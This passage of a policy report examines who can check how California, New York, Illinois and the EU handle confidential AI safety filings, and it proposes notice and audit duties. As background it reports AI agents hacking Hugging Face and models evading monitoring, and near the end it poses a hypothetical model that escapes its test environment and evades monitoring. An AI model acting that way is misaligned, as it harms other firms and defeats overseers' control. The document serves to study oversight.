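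The office also has no express power under the Act to demand more documents from a developer, even if a summary looks incomplete.

### What a yearly total can hide

The yearly report could be accurate and still reveal almost nothing about how the office behaved. These two imaginary years could produce the same published figure:

| | Year A | Year B |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Four, from four companies | Four, from one company |
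| Cause | Four unrelated faults | The same fault each time |
| Time before anyone read them | Two days | Five months |
| What the office did next | Warned other agencies | Nothing |
| Published total | Four incidents reviewed | Four incidents reviewed |

The office could choose to publish more, but the Act forbids it to include anything that would compromise trade secrets, and even a total can reveal what a company reported. If only two companies reported incidents and the total was three, a company that had reported one would know that the other had reported two. The office could use this risk as a reason to publish less.

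The total will also miss serious events that fall outside the definition of a critical safety incident. SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that the gap arose from late amendments made to answer opponents' concerns. The amendments limited several kinds of incident to those that cause harm. For example, a loss of control now counts only if it kills or injures someone.

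A month after the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Unless the Legislature changes the definition of a critical safety incident, the office could truthfully report none for a year in which one company's agents spent more than two days hacking another.

### Why an emergency office, and what it has set up

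Early versions of the bill sent incident reports to the state attorney general. The same late amendments replaced the attorney general with the Office of Emergency Services, as the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show. One likely reason for the change is that the office already ran the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, which helps public bodies defend themselves against hackers. Developers may also be more candid with an office that cannot sue them.

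The choice makes sense for an attack that is still under way, but the Act sends the most urgent cases to the police or another authority first. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that these bodies could respond in ways the office might not be able to. Much of the office's remaining work is slower, such as judging a company's argument that an unreleased model is safe. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have created a specialist Board of Frontier Models, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

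Cal OES has set up its filing portal but does not state on the portal's page how many people review AI filings, what the work costs or how many filings have arrived. The first official information on incidents is due in 2027, and the Act never requires the office to disclose how many internal-use summaries it received. A legislator therefore cannot tell from the public record whether a team of specialists reads the filings or one cybersecurity analyst with other duties.

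The arrangements may still change. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047 (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argued that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois have already copied much of SB 53's wording, including most of its limits on what legislators learn.

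### Who could open California's files

The State Auditor, who works independently of the governor's departments, is the official best placed to examine California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no inspector general. State law gives the Auditor access to any state agency's records, including confidential ones, and makes it a crime for the Auditor's staff to reveal what the law keeps secret. SB 53 does not limit this access, because its exemption applies only to public-records requests.

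The Auditor could compare the portal's log with developers' copies of their filings, then publish findings about the office's conduct without describing any model.

Any legislator can ask for an audit, but the Joint Legislative Audit Committee decides which requests to approve. The Auditor can start some reviews of high-risk agencies without a request. The Auditor also investigates complaints from state employees about improper conduct, so an employee who saw a colleague suppress a warning could report it outside the office.

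In December 2019 the Auditor reported that California was not adequately prepared to protect its most vulnerable residents from natural disasters, partly because the office had given counties too little help in planning for people with disabilities and others who might need assistance. That report is weak evidence about how the office handles AI filings, but it shows that the Auditor reviews the office's performance as well as its spending. In 2023 the Auditor also found weaknesses in how the Department of Technology oversaw other agencies' information security. Under SB 53, that department advises the Legislature on which models and companies the Act should cover.

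State agencies sometimes resist audits. In 2017 the California State Auditor found that the University of California president's office had interfered with confidential surveys that auditors sent to the university's campuses. The Legislature responded by allowing fines of up to $5,000 for people who deliberately obstruct an audit.

California's legislative committees have the usual powers over hearings, documents and budgets, but they are guaranteed only the yearly report. The Legislature could fix this by changing "may" to "must" in the Act, so that a committee bound to secrecy would receive every incident report.

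The attorney general is a less natural overseer of the Office of Emergency Services, because the attorney general enforces SB 53 against developers and normally represents state agencies in court. An inquiry into the office could mean investigating a client. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, targets a developer, OpenAI, and its caption cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The lawsuit may reveal what OpenAI knew before the attack, but the Office of Emergency Services is not a defendant.

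Outside groups can do some of the checking, but only of what developers publish. In September the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, alleged that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 by releasing models without risk assessments it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Anyone could check that allegation against OpenAI's website. If a company had instead failed to send the state a confidential summary, the Midas Project would have had no public documents to check.

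### New York's eight legislators

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In September, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time employee of the new AI oversight office in the Department of Financial Services (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By mid-November, the office had opened registration for large developers, and the state attorney general had announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

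The final text of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives the office more freedom than California's has. The office can share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with "other governmental entities", and they remain exempt from public-records requests afterward. It must consider sending them to the attorney general. It must also review incident reports, and it may, but need not, weigh the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing one.

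New York's office can also write rules requiring developers to report more, for example about what happened after an incident. California's office has no similar general power. If the summaries proved too thin, New York could therefore require more reporting without a new law.

From 2028 the office must send a yearly report to the governor and eight legislators. The legislators are the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of one technology committee in each chamber. The group closely resembles the Gang of Eight in Congress, whose members are briefed on classified intelligence. The New York report contains anonymised totals, recommendations and whatever else the office considers relevant, but the law does not give the legislators a right to see the filings behind it.

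The confidentiality rules may also contain a drafting mistake. The law exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from public-records requests, but the duty to file these summaries is in section 1422. A judge would probably follow the obvious intention, and other exemptions protect trade secrets, but someone could still use the error to argue for the release of a summary. The legislature could remove the doubt by correcting the section number.

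New York's elected State Comptroller audits state agencies and has already audited an AI regulator. In December 2025 the office reported on New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144, which requires employers to have automated hiring tools independently tested for bias. City officials had found one problem among the 32 companies they reviewed, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The city was rebuilding its enforcement by April 2026, according to *New York AI laws, the working playbook for April 2026* (Braidwood, 2026), a guide from a company that sells AI compliance services.

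The hiring audit is good evidence that a general auditor can catch a regulator missing violations. But the auditors could check the companies' notices themselves because the notices were public. They would need the office's records and someone able to judge a risk assessment to do the same with confidential AI filings.

New York's state inspector general can also investigate the department. The governor appoints the inspector general, so the Comptroller is better placed to examine a decision the governor's staff influenced.

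### Illinois's second reader and its private auditors

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law requires both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general to review each incident report. If the agency failed to act on a warning, the separately elected attorney general would still have a copy. This safeguard does not cover the internal-use summaries, which go only to the agency. California and New York have no such safeguard.

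Illinois is also the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. California's bill would have required audits from 2030, but the September 2025 amendments removed that requirement. New York's legislators had removed a similar requirement from their bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

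The audits begin in 2028. Under the law from the Illinois General Assembly, different people will see different amounts of each one:

1. The auditor may see all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes.
2. The developer receives the full report and must keep it for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.
3. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general.

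The state is therefore entitled to roughly what the public gets. The law exempts any unredacted audit report "in the possession of" the agency or the attorney general from public-records requests, so its drafters apparently expected the state might sometimes obtain one. But they did not give the agency an express right to demand one.

The audits examine the developer, not the state agency. They check whether the developer followed the section of the law on safety frameworks, risk assessments and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor might notice an unreported incident while checking whether the company followed its own procedures, but the law doesn't specifically require auditors to look for one.

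Illinois's Auditor General, whom the legislature appoints for ten years, examines every state agency at least once every two years, including its cybersecurity. These examinations could cover the AI filings as part of their normal schedule, while a California audit would probably need a legislator to request it and a committee to agree.

### The three laws compared

| | California | New York | Illinois |
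|---|---|---|---|
| Holding agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; attorney general also gets incident reports |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Express power to pass on incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
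| Express power to pass on internal-use summaries | No | Yes | No |
| First yearly report | 2027 | 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Who receives it | Legislature and governor | Eight legislators and governor | Legislature and governor |
| Independent audits of developers | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Who pays for the agency's work | State | Large developers | Large developers |
| Who can audit the agency | State Auditor | State Comptroller | Auditor General |

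New York has the most flexible agency, and Illinois has the best protection against a single official ignoring an incident. California's office has been receiving filings since January 2026, a year earlier than the others, but has the weakest tools. None of the three states requires its agency to show a legislator an original filing.

The payments from developers in New York and Illinois should make it easier to hire specialists. They could also make an agency reluctant to upset the companies that fund it, but the risk is small because the payments are compulsory.

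### Is there enough work for a watchdog?

A sceptic could reply that these agencies may receive only a few dozen summaries and no incident reports in a typical year, so the benefit of giving each one its own inspector general would not justify the cost. Each additional person who sees the confidential information also adds some risk of a leak.

A state would not need a new permanent office to check its AI regulator. If six large developers each filed a summary every three months, the state would receive 24 a year. An auditor who spent two days on each would need 48 working days, about a fifth of a working year, so an existing auditor could read every summary instead of a sample. Only a few more people would see the summaries, and they already handle confidential tax and health records.

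A low count is also weak evidence that nothing needs checking. If California reports no incidents, developers may have had none, they may have interpreted the definition narrowly, or the office may have chosen not to review warnings from the public. Only someone with access to the portal could tell these possibilities apart.

The three states will receive filings from mostly the same companies, so they could also share the work. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan 2026, in *Lawfare*) proposes that states exchange confidential AI reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York's power to send filings to other governmental entities is broad enough to allow this. California and Illinois list as recipients only their own legislatures and governors, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies,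 which probably means agencies of the same state.

Sharing the summaries would let officials compare what a company told each state. If a developer's New York summary mentioned a model's attempt to evade monitoring but its California summary left it out, neither state could discover the difference alone.

### What federal law could change

Congress could end these arrangements by passing a law that overrides state regulation of frontier AI. No such law appears to have displaced any of the three by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI laws, days before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, according to Jones Walker. The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in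 court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

The states have presented their laws partly as a substitute for federal action. When Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the President "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling, the Daily Herald reported. If Congress preempted the state laws, developers could stop filing with the states. State auditors could still examine how a state agency had handled its old filings, but they would have no authority over any federal agency that received new ones.

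Some filings could go to the federal government instead of the states, even without preemption. All three laws let developers satisfy state rules by following federal ones that the state agency has accepted as equivalent. New York requires companies that do this to still send it copies of their incident reports. California and Illinois do not, so their agencies, and anyone auditing them, might not learn of incidents that developers reported only to the federal government. Illinois reduces that risk by accepting only federal rules that also require independent audits.

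California's Act contains one more exception, which the other two states did not copy. The Act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. If a federal agency tested a model under a contract that barred the company from disclosing the results, the company could argue that it no longer had to include them in its summary to California. If it left them out, the State Auditor would find nothing missing from the office's files, because the office would never have received the results.

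## Who checks the European Union's AI Office

The European Union's regulator can demand far more from AI developers than California, New York or Illinois can. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, rather than an independent agency, and the Commission takes the formal decisions under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Checking the office therefore means checking the Commission. The bodies that do this rely mostly on general rights to documents, which they had before anyone filed a report on an AI model.

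### What developers send to Brussels

The Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under these rules and a related code, the AI Office can receive:

- Technical documentation, which describes how a developer trained and tested a model. The developer must keep it up to date, but the office gets it only on request. Most open-source models are exempt.
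- Serious-incident reports from developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.
- Model reports, in which a developer explains why it considers a systemic-risk model safe enough to release. These come from companies that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025.

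The Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the Code adds deadlines. A signatory has two days to make a first report if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused.

The AI Office gets much more information from a model report than California gets from a quarterly summary. Signatories must send the report with no redactions except those required by national security law, normally by the day they release the model. As in the American federal scheme, tying the deadline to release could leave out models that companies keep internal.

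The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Misleading answers can also lead to a fine.

More detailed rules entered into force on 10 August, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces them. The Commission's testers may ask for source code, model weights and any access the developer gives its own employees. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

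The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logs that would record what the testers did, if the evaluation's integrity or confidentiality depends on it. This stops the developer from learning how the test works. But it may leave the Commission with the only full record of the test, so an overseer could not check the Commission's account against the developer's logs.

### The duty of confidentiality

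Article 78 of the Act (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*) requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the law to protect trade secrets, including source code. The official explanation in the European Commission's *Recital 167* adds national security, the integrity of legal proceedings and the effective implementation of the Act to the list of interests to protect. Officials also have a general duty of professional secrecy under the EU treaties, which continues after they leave their jobs.

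Authorities must delete the data they collect once they no longer need it for its original purpose. Officials who decided that a warning needed no action might then delete it, leaving an overseer nothing to examine.

Article 78 of the AI Act does not list the European Parliament, the European Ombudsman or the EU's auditors among those allowed to read confidential information, but it does not exclude them either. Where a treaty gives an overseer a right to documents, Article 78 cannot take it away, because treaties rank above ordinary EU laws. The Commission has more room to refuse where the right comes only from an agreement between institutions. An analysis published by Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that Article 78 looks balanced but works unevenly in practice, and proposed access on confidential but enforceable terms.

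### What Parliament can demand

Any member of the European Parliament can put written questions to the Commission, and Article 230 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the Commission to reply. Parliament's rules set a deadline of six weeks, or three for a priority question. But the Commission does not have to provide documents with its answer. It could reply that it was assessing a report, and the member would have no way to check.

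A 2010 framework agreement between Parliament and the Commission covers confidential documents. Parliament's President, its leadership bodies and the chairs of the committees concerned can ask for them, but an ordinary member cannot. The two institutions then settle how members will read the material, for instance in a secure reading room or at a closed meeting. If they cannot agree, the Commission must give its final position in writing, and Parliament may go to court.

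The agreement does not cover unfinished competition cases or infringement cases, in which the Commission accuses someone of breaking EU law. It does not mention AI Act investigations, which did not exist in 2010. Commission lawyers could argue that the same exclusion should apply, since the procedure for fining AI developers resembles the one for fining cartels. That argument would be weaker for routine model reports, which arrive before any investigation.

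Parliament has a stronger right when it reviews the budget. Each year it decides whether to approve how the Commission spent EU money, and under Article 319 the Commission must supply "any necessary information" that Parliament requests for this purpose. Members could use this to ask how many people read AI filings and what the work costs. They would struggle to show that they needed a particular company's report to judge a budget.

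A quarter of Parliament's members can request a committee of inquiry into suspected maladministration. Under a 1995 decision, the Commission must give the committee the documents it needs, unless secrecy rules prevent it. The committee cannot compel a witness to attend or punish one who lies. It also cannot investigate facts that a court is examining, so a developer's lawsuit over a fine could halt an inquiry into how officials had handled that developer's filings.

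Such a committee has nevertheless found that the Commission ignored a warning. After Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had cheated in emissions tests, Parliament investigated what the Commission had known. The committee reported in 2017 that the Commission's own research centre had for years measured far higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory, and that officials had not followed this up properly, which it called maladministration. This is good evidence that legislators can find out afterwards what officials neglected, but they began looking only after American regulators had exposed the cheating.

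In 2024, Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees set up a joint group to monitor the AI Act, with Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara as co-chairs. The group can question officials regularly and build up knowledge, but neither it nor Parliament's technology panel has a separate right to documents.

### The Ombudsman, the auditors and the data protection supervisor

The European Ombudsman, whom Parliament elects, has better access to files than Parliament's own members. Under Article 228, the Ombudsman investigates maladministration by EU institutions, either on its own initiative or after a complaint from any EU citizen or resident. A 2021 regulation requires the institutions to supply the information the Ombudsman requests. The Ombudsman must follow security rules for classified or sensitive papers and may not pass on their contents.

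Unjustified delay and failure to act both count as maladministration. The Ombudsman's staff could therefore read an incident report, look for evidence that an official had assessed it and, if they found none, publish a finding of neglect without describing the model. They would have a weaker case if an official had read the report and wrongly judged it harmless, because the Ombudsman rarely second-guesses technical decisions. The Ombudsman can only recommend a remedy. If the Commission rejects it, the next step is a special report to Parliament.

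The European Court of Auditors, which is an audit office rather than a court, has the firmest legal right to documents. Article 287 obliges other EU institutions to forward any document it needs to examine the EU's revenue and spending, including whether officials managed the money well. The auditors interpret this task broadly. In 2020 they reviewed the Commission's enforcement of merger and antitrust law, which also depends on companies' confidential papers. They could similarly examine whether the AI Office makes good use of the filings it collects. Their 2024 report on AI dealt with investment and coordination, and came out more than a year before the Act's duties on general-purpose models began.

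The European Data Protection Supervisor can obtain any information it needs from the Commission and enter its premises, but only to check how the Commission handles personal data. In March 2024 the supervisor found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 had broken data protection law and ordered changes. The supervisor could intervene if the AI Office exposed the names of people in an incident report, but it has no authority to check whether anyone acted on the report.

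### The advisers who may see filings

Some outsiders work much more closely with the AI Office than these overseers do. The AI Board has one representative from each member state, and the office must consult it before evaluating a model. The data protection supervisor attends its meetings as an observer.

The Board's meetings cover more than enforcement. The agenda for its November meeting included industrial policy, national trials of autonomous vehicles and a review of technological developments, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Two days before that meeting, the AI Office had updated the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, on its enforcement work and on recent incidents. Such a briefing can alert members to a problem, but the office decides what to include.

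A scientific panel of 60 independent experts has more technical knowledge than the Board. Its members have signed confidentiality declarations, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, and held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models. They first met in person on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

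The scientific panel can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model if a simple majority agrees. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert allows the Commission to demand documents or evaluate the model. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also seek information from a developer, but the Act requires the request to go through the Commission.

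These bodies help the AI Office make decisions. They have no right to examine its files afterwards to find out why it did not act. The Commission is free to disregard their advice, and it also chooses the panel's experts. An expert who thought the office had ignored an alert would still have a duty to keep the underlying filing secret.

### Judges and public access

A developer can ask the EU's courts to annul a decision against it, and the judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Before the Commission decides, the developer gets access to the investigation file, but not to the internal papers of the Commission, the Board or the panel. Nobody else has a right to that file under the August rules. An outsider who wanted the Commission to act would face much the same obstacle as in an American court, because Article 265 lets private parties complain only that an institution failed to address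 a decision to them.

Parliament can sue the Commission for failing to act. It did so in October 2021, when it thought the Commission was too slow to use a new law protecting the EU budget from breaches of the rule of law, and later withdrew the case. But Parliament would first need to know about the inaction, and the AI Act mostly provides that the Commission "may" use its powers.

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to documents that the EU institutions hold. The Commission has 15 working days to answer a request. It can refuse if release would harm public security. It can also refuse if release would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The applicant can ask the Commission to reconsider and then go to the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. The court's judges may read the disputed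 document without showing it to the applicant.

The Commission can refuse access to some kinds of file without examining each document. The Court of Justice accepted a general presumption of secrecy for state-aid files in 2010 and for cartel files in 2014. An applicant can overcome the presumption by showing that it does not cover a particular document or that an overriding public interest justifies disclosure, but this is difficult without having seen the file.

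The Commission would probably claim the same presumption for an investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Its case would be weaker for routine filings. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), a drug company tried to stop the EU's medicines regulator from releasing a clinical study report the company had filed to get a drug approved. The Court of Justice allowed the release because the company had not shown specifically how disclosure would harm its commercial interests. A model report is similar in that a company also files it to show a product is safe. But the medicines regulator wanted to release the report, whereas the AI Office could cite Article 78 to refuse.

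### Trade papers, vaccine contracts and text messages

Members of Parliament have had to fight for secret documents before, and the results suggest what would happen if they asked for AI filings.

Members of the European Parliament gained the most access to confidential papers on trade. When the EU began negotiating a trade agreement with the United States in 2013, only a limited group of members could read the restricted papers. Parliament pressed for more, and from December 2015 every member could consult the negotiating texts in a secure reading room where phones and copying were banned. Parliament has rights in trade negotiations that it lacks on AI. Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the other institutions to keep Parliament "immediately and fully informed" of international negotiations, and Parliament can veto most trade agreements. In 2014 the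 Court of Justice annulled a decision on an agreement with Mauritius because the Council, which represents national governments, had told Parliament about it too late.

Members had less leverage over vaccine contracts. The Commission had negotiated these with drug companies on behalf of the member states, and Parliament did not need to approve them. In January 2021 the Commission let members read one contract, with CureVac, in a reading room. Officials had already blacked out important parts, and members had less than an hour to read it.

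Margrete Auken and other Green members then requested the contracts as ordinary citizens under Regulation 1049/2001. They received redacted versions and sued. On 17 July 2024 the General Court ruled partly in their favour. It found that the Commission had not shown how disclosing the clauses on compensating the companies for damages claims would harm their commercial interests. It also found that the public had an interest in knowing who had negotiated the contracts, to check for conflicts of interest. The court upheld other redactions. The Commission appealed.

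The ruling helps anyone seeking AI filings, because it requires the Commission to explain how disclosing each clause would cause harm. But the members knew that the contracts existed, and they waited three and a half years for a judgment after requesting the contracts in early 2021.

The text-message case concerned documents whose existence was in doubt. In 2021 the New York Times reported that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had exchanged messages with Pfizer's chief executive while the Commission was negotiating a very large vaccine purchase. A journalist asked for the messages, and the Commission replied that it had none. In 2022 the Ombudsman found maladministration because the Commission had not asked the president's office to look for text messages, but the Commission did not change its answer.

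The newspaper sued, and on 14 May 2025 the General Court annulled the refusal. Courts normally presume that an institution is telling the truth when it denies having a document. The judges held that the newspaper had rebutted this presumption with consistent evidence that the messages had existed. The Commission therefore had to explain credibly where it had searched and what had happened to the messages, including whether someone had deleted them, and it had not done so. The Commission did not appeal. It later told the newspaper that the president's head of cabinet had looked at the messages in 2021 and thought them too minor to keep. Some members of the European Parliament forced a vote in July 2025 on removing the whole Commission, partly because of this affair, and lost by 360 votes to 175.

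Although the newspaper won the legal argument, it never got the messages. Similarly, the overseers' rights to documents would not help them if a developer warned an AI official by telephone or text and the official did not record the warning.

### The enquiries to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's response to the summer's hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models is the first real example of how it uses AI filings. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, so at least one incident filing appears to exist.

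On 31 July senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Commission first used its new powers in August, when it demanded information from leading developers about safety, cybersecurity and copyright. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies.

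The enquiries became more specific in October. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to Uuk, a Commission spokesperson later said the Commission had asked, among other things, how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and about reports that new models are technically harder to monitor.

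*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

The Act may not cover the incidents. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Küsters argued in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason. The exemption does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which an escape hardly resembles.

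There are also arguments that the exemption does not apply. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, is on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* pointed out, so OpenAI has continuing duties to secure it and report incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Virkkunen has also said that existing laws can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). If the exemption does apply, developers could lawfully withhold similar incidents in future, and the Commission would have no reports of them for overseers to examine.

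Members of the European Parliament have mostly had to argue from outside the AI Office. They could influence the Code of Practice because the Commission published drafts of it, and in March 2025 several who had negotiated the Act complained that a draft made too many risk assessments voluntary. They have had less information about enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Axel Voss, a German member from von der Leyen's party, said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. Two other members joined an open letter in November asking EU leaders to follow the enquiries with evaluations and fines if necessary. The letter also noted that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

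None of this shows that the AI Office has neglected a filing. It acted within weeks of getting its powers and rejected answers that it found inadequate. It is also small for the job. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and they have to read long model reports from several companies while handling the enquiries.

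### Could a member of Parliament discover a neglected filing?

A member of the European Parliament who already knew about the filing would have a fair chance of finding out how it was handled. Members know from the press that OpenAI notified the EU about Hugging Face, so one of them could ask the Commission when the notification arrived and which unit assessed it. If the answer was evasive, a committee chair could request the file, or the member could complain to the Ombudsman, who could read the notification and any notes on it. The process might take a year or more, and the Commission could cite an open investigation to justify delay.

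Outside scrutiny is much less likely for a filing that nobody has mentioned in public. Suppose a company admitted in a model report that it had skipped an important safety test, and the AI Office filed the report unread. The company would have no reason to complain, and the Act does not require the Commission to tell Parliament that the report arrived or how many it received that year. By August 2028 the Commission must evaluate how well the AI Office is working and report to Parliament, but it will be assessing its own department and does not have to account for individual filings.

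The Court of Auditors could uncover the unread report if it chose to audit the AI Office and sampled its files. Otherwise the member would probably depend on someone inside the office to disclose it. EU staff rules protect an official who reports serious wrongdoing to the President of Parliament, the Court of Auditors or the Ombudsman. The official must honestly believe the allegation, and must first have reported it internally or to the EU's anti-fraud office and allowed reasonable time for action. An official who met these conditions could tell Parliament's President about the unread report, but not a journalist.

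## Access rights and reporting duties that AI overseers would need

In both Europe and the United States, an overseer may never learn of an AI filing that an agency has neglected. Tracing a hypothetical incident through the federal, Californian and European systems helps show where a warning can stop and which new duties would be most useful.

### A model that left its test environment

Suppose a developer in California discovers on 1 March 2027 that an unreleased model has escaped its test environment. The model evaded the company's monitoring and spent nine hours on another firm's servers before staff stopped it. It injured nobody. The company reports the incident in confidence the same day to CAISSI, California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU's AI Office. At each agency, an official files the report and does nothing more.

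| | Federal | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer have to report? | No | Only if the escape involved deception that showed a much higher catastrophic risk | Doubtful, because the model was never on the market |
| Must the agency do anything? | No | Review the report | No |
| Which overseer must it tell? | None | The Legislature, through a yearly total | None |
| Who could open the file? | Commerce Department's inspector general, GAO, congressional committees | State Auditor | Ombudsman, Court of Auditors |

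Within the federal government, the report can be traced only to the day it reaches CAISSI. Executive Order 14409 sets up voluntary testing and does not require incident reports, so CAISSI has the report only because the company chose to send it. The inspector general could read it, but only after deciding to audit CAISSI.

In California, the escape would count as a critical safety incident only under the clause on models that deceive their developers, because nobody was hurt. If it did count, the office would have to review the report, but an official could comply by reading it and closing it. In 2028 the Legislature would probably receive a total that included the incident. However, the law requires figures on incidents the office has reviewed, so the office could leave this one out if nobody had opened the report.

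In the EU, reporting stops within the Commission. The Ombudsman and the auditors have strong rights to documents, but someone would have to give them a reason to request any.

The firm whose servers the model used might notice and complain about the developer, but it would not know that three agencies had received a warning.

### Telling overseers that a filing exists

The most useful new duty would be to notify legislators of incidents by a deadline. The agency could have 14 days from receiving an incident report to tell the senior members of both parties on named committees, and 60 days to tell them what it had done in response. The clock has to start when the report arrives. If it started only when an official made a decision about the report, the official could prevent notice by ignoring the report.

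A fixed deadline for reporting incidents would leave officials less room for interpretation than the duty to keep committees "fully and currently informed" did in 2001–05. Meeting it would take some staff time, and more people would learn of each incident. The notice could therefore give only the date, the type of incident and the agency's response, and leave the technical details in the agency's files.

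Officials can still miss a deadline, as apparently happened with the complaint about Tulsi Gabbard. It would be safer for the filing portal to send the inspector general a copy automatically, so the agency doesn't have to forward anything. Illinois already has a second recipient for its incident reports. However, this creates a second set of files to protect from hackers.

### Reading the files and checking them

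Committees would need a few technical specialists with security clearances to interpret the information they received. Senator Rockefeller had no such adviser in 2003. The specialists should use the committee's own computers where possible, to avoid the interference that Senate staff faced when they investigated the CIA. They would be expensive to hire, and their clearances could take months.

An inspector general could also review the agency once a year. The auditors would list every filing that had gone more than 60 days without a recorded decision, ask why, and test the security of the system that held the filings. An inspector general similarly found years of errors in the FBI's reports to Congress by checking case files. The review would take auditors away from other work, and it would come too late to stop a fast-moving danger.

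A log of everyone who reads the confidential files would be cheaper. It would help to detect a theft like that of the CIA's hacking tools, and to answer the questions that GAO could not settle about DOGE. But a log can show an agency which files the people investigating it are reading. The inspector general should keep the part of the log that records overseers' access, so that agency officials cannot follow an inquiry as it develops.

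### Protecting staff and inspectors

Congress could extend the intelligence agencies' urgent-concern procedure to anyone who handles confidential AI filings, including a CAISSI employee who knew about the ignored report. Congress should also let people file a complaint without going through any official they accuse, which the procedure did not allow in Gabbard's case. Inspectors will have to spend time on some complaints that are mistaken or political.

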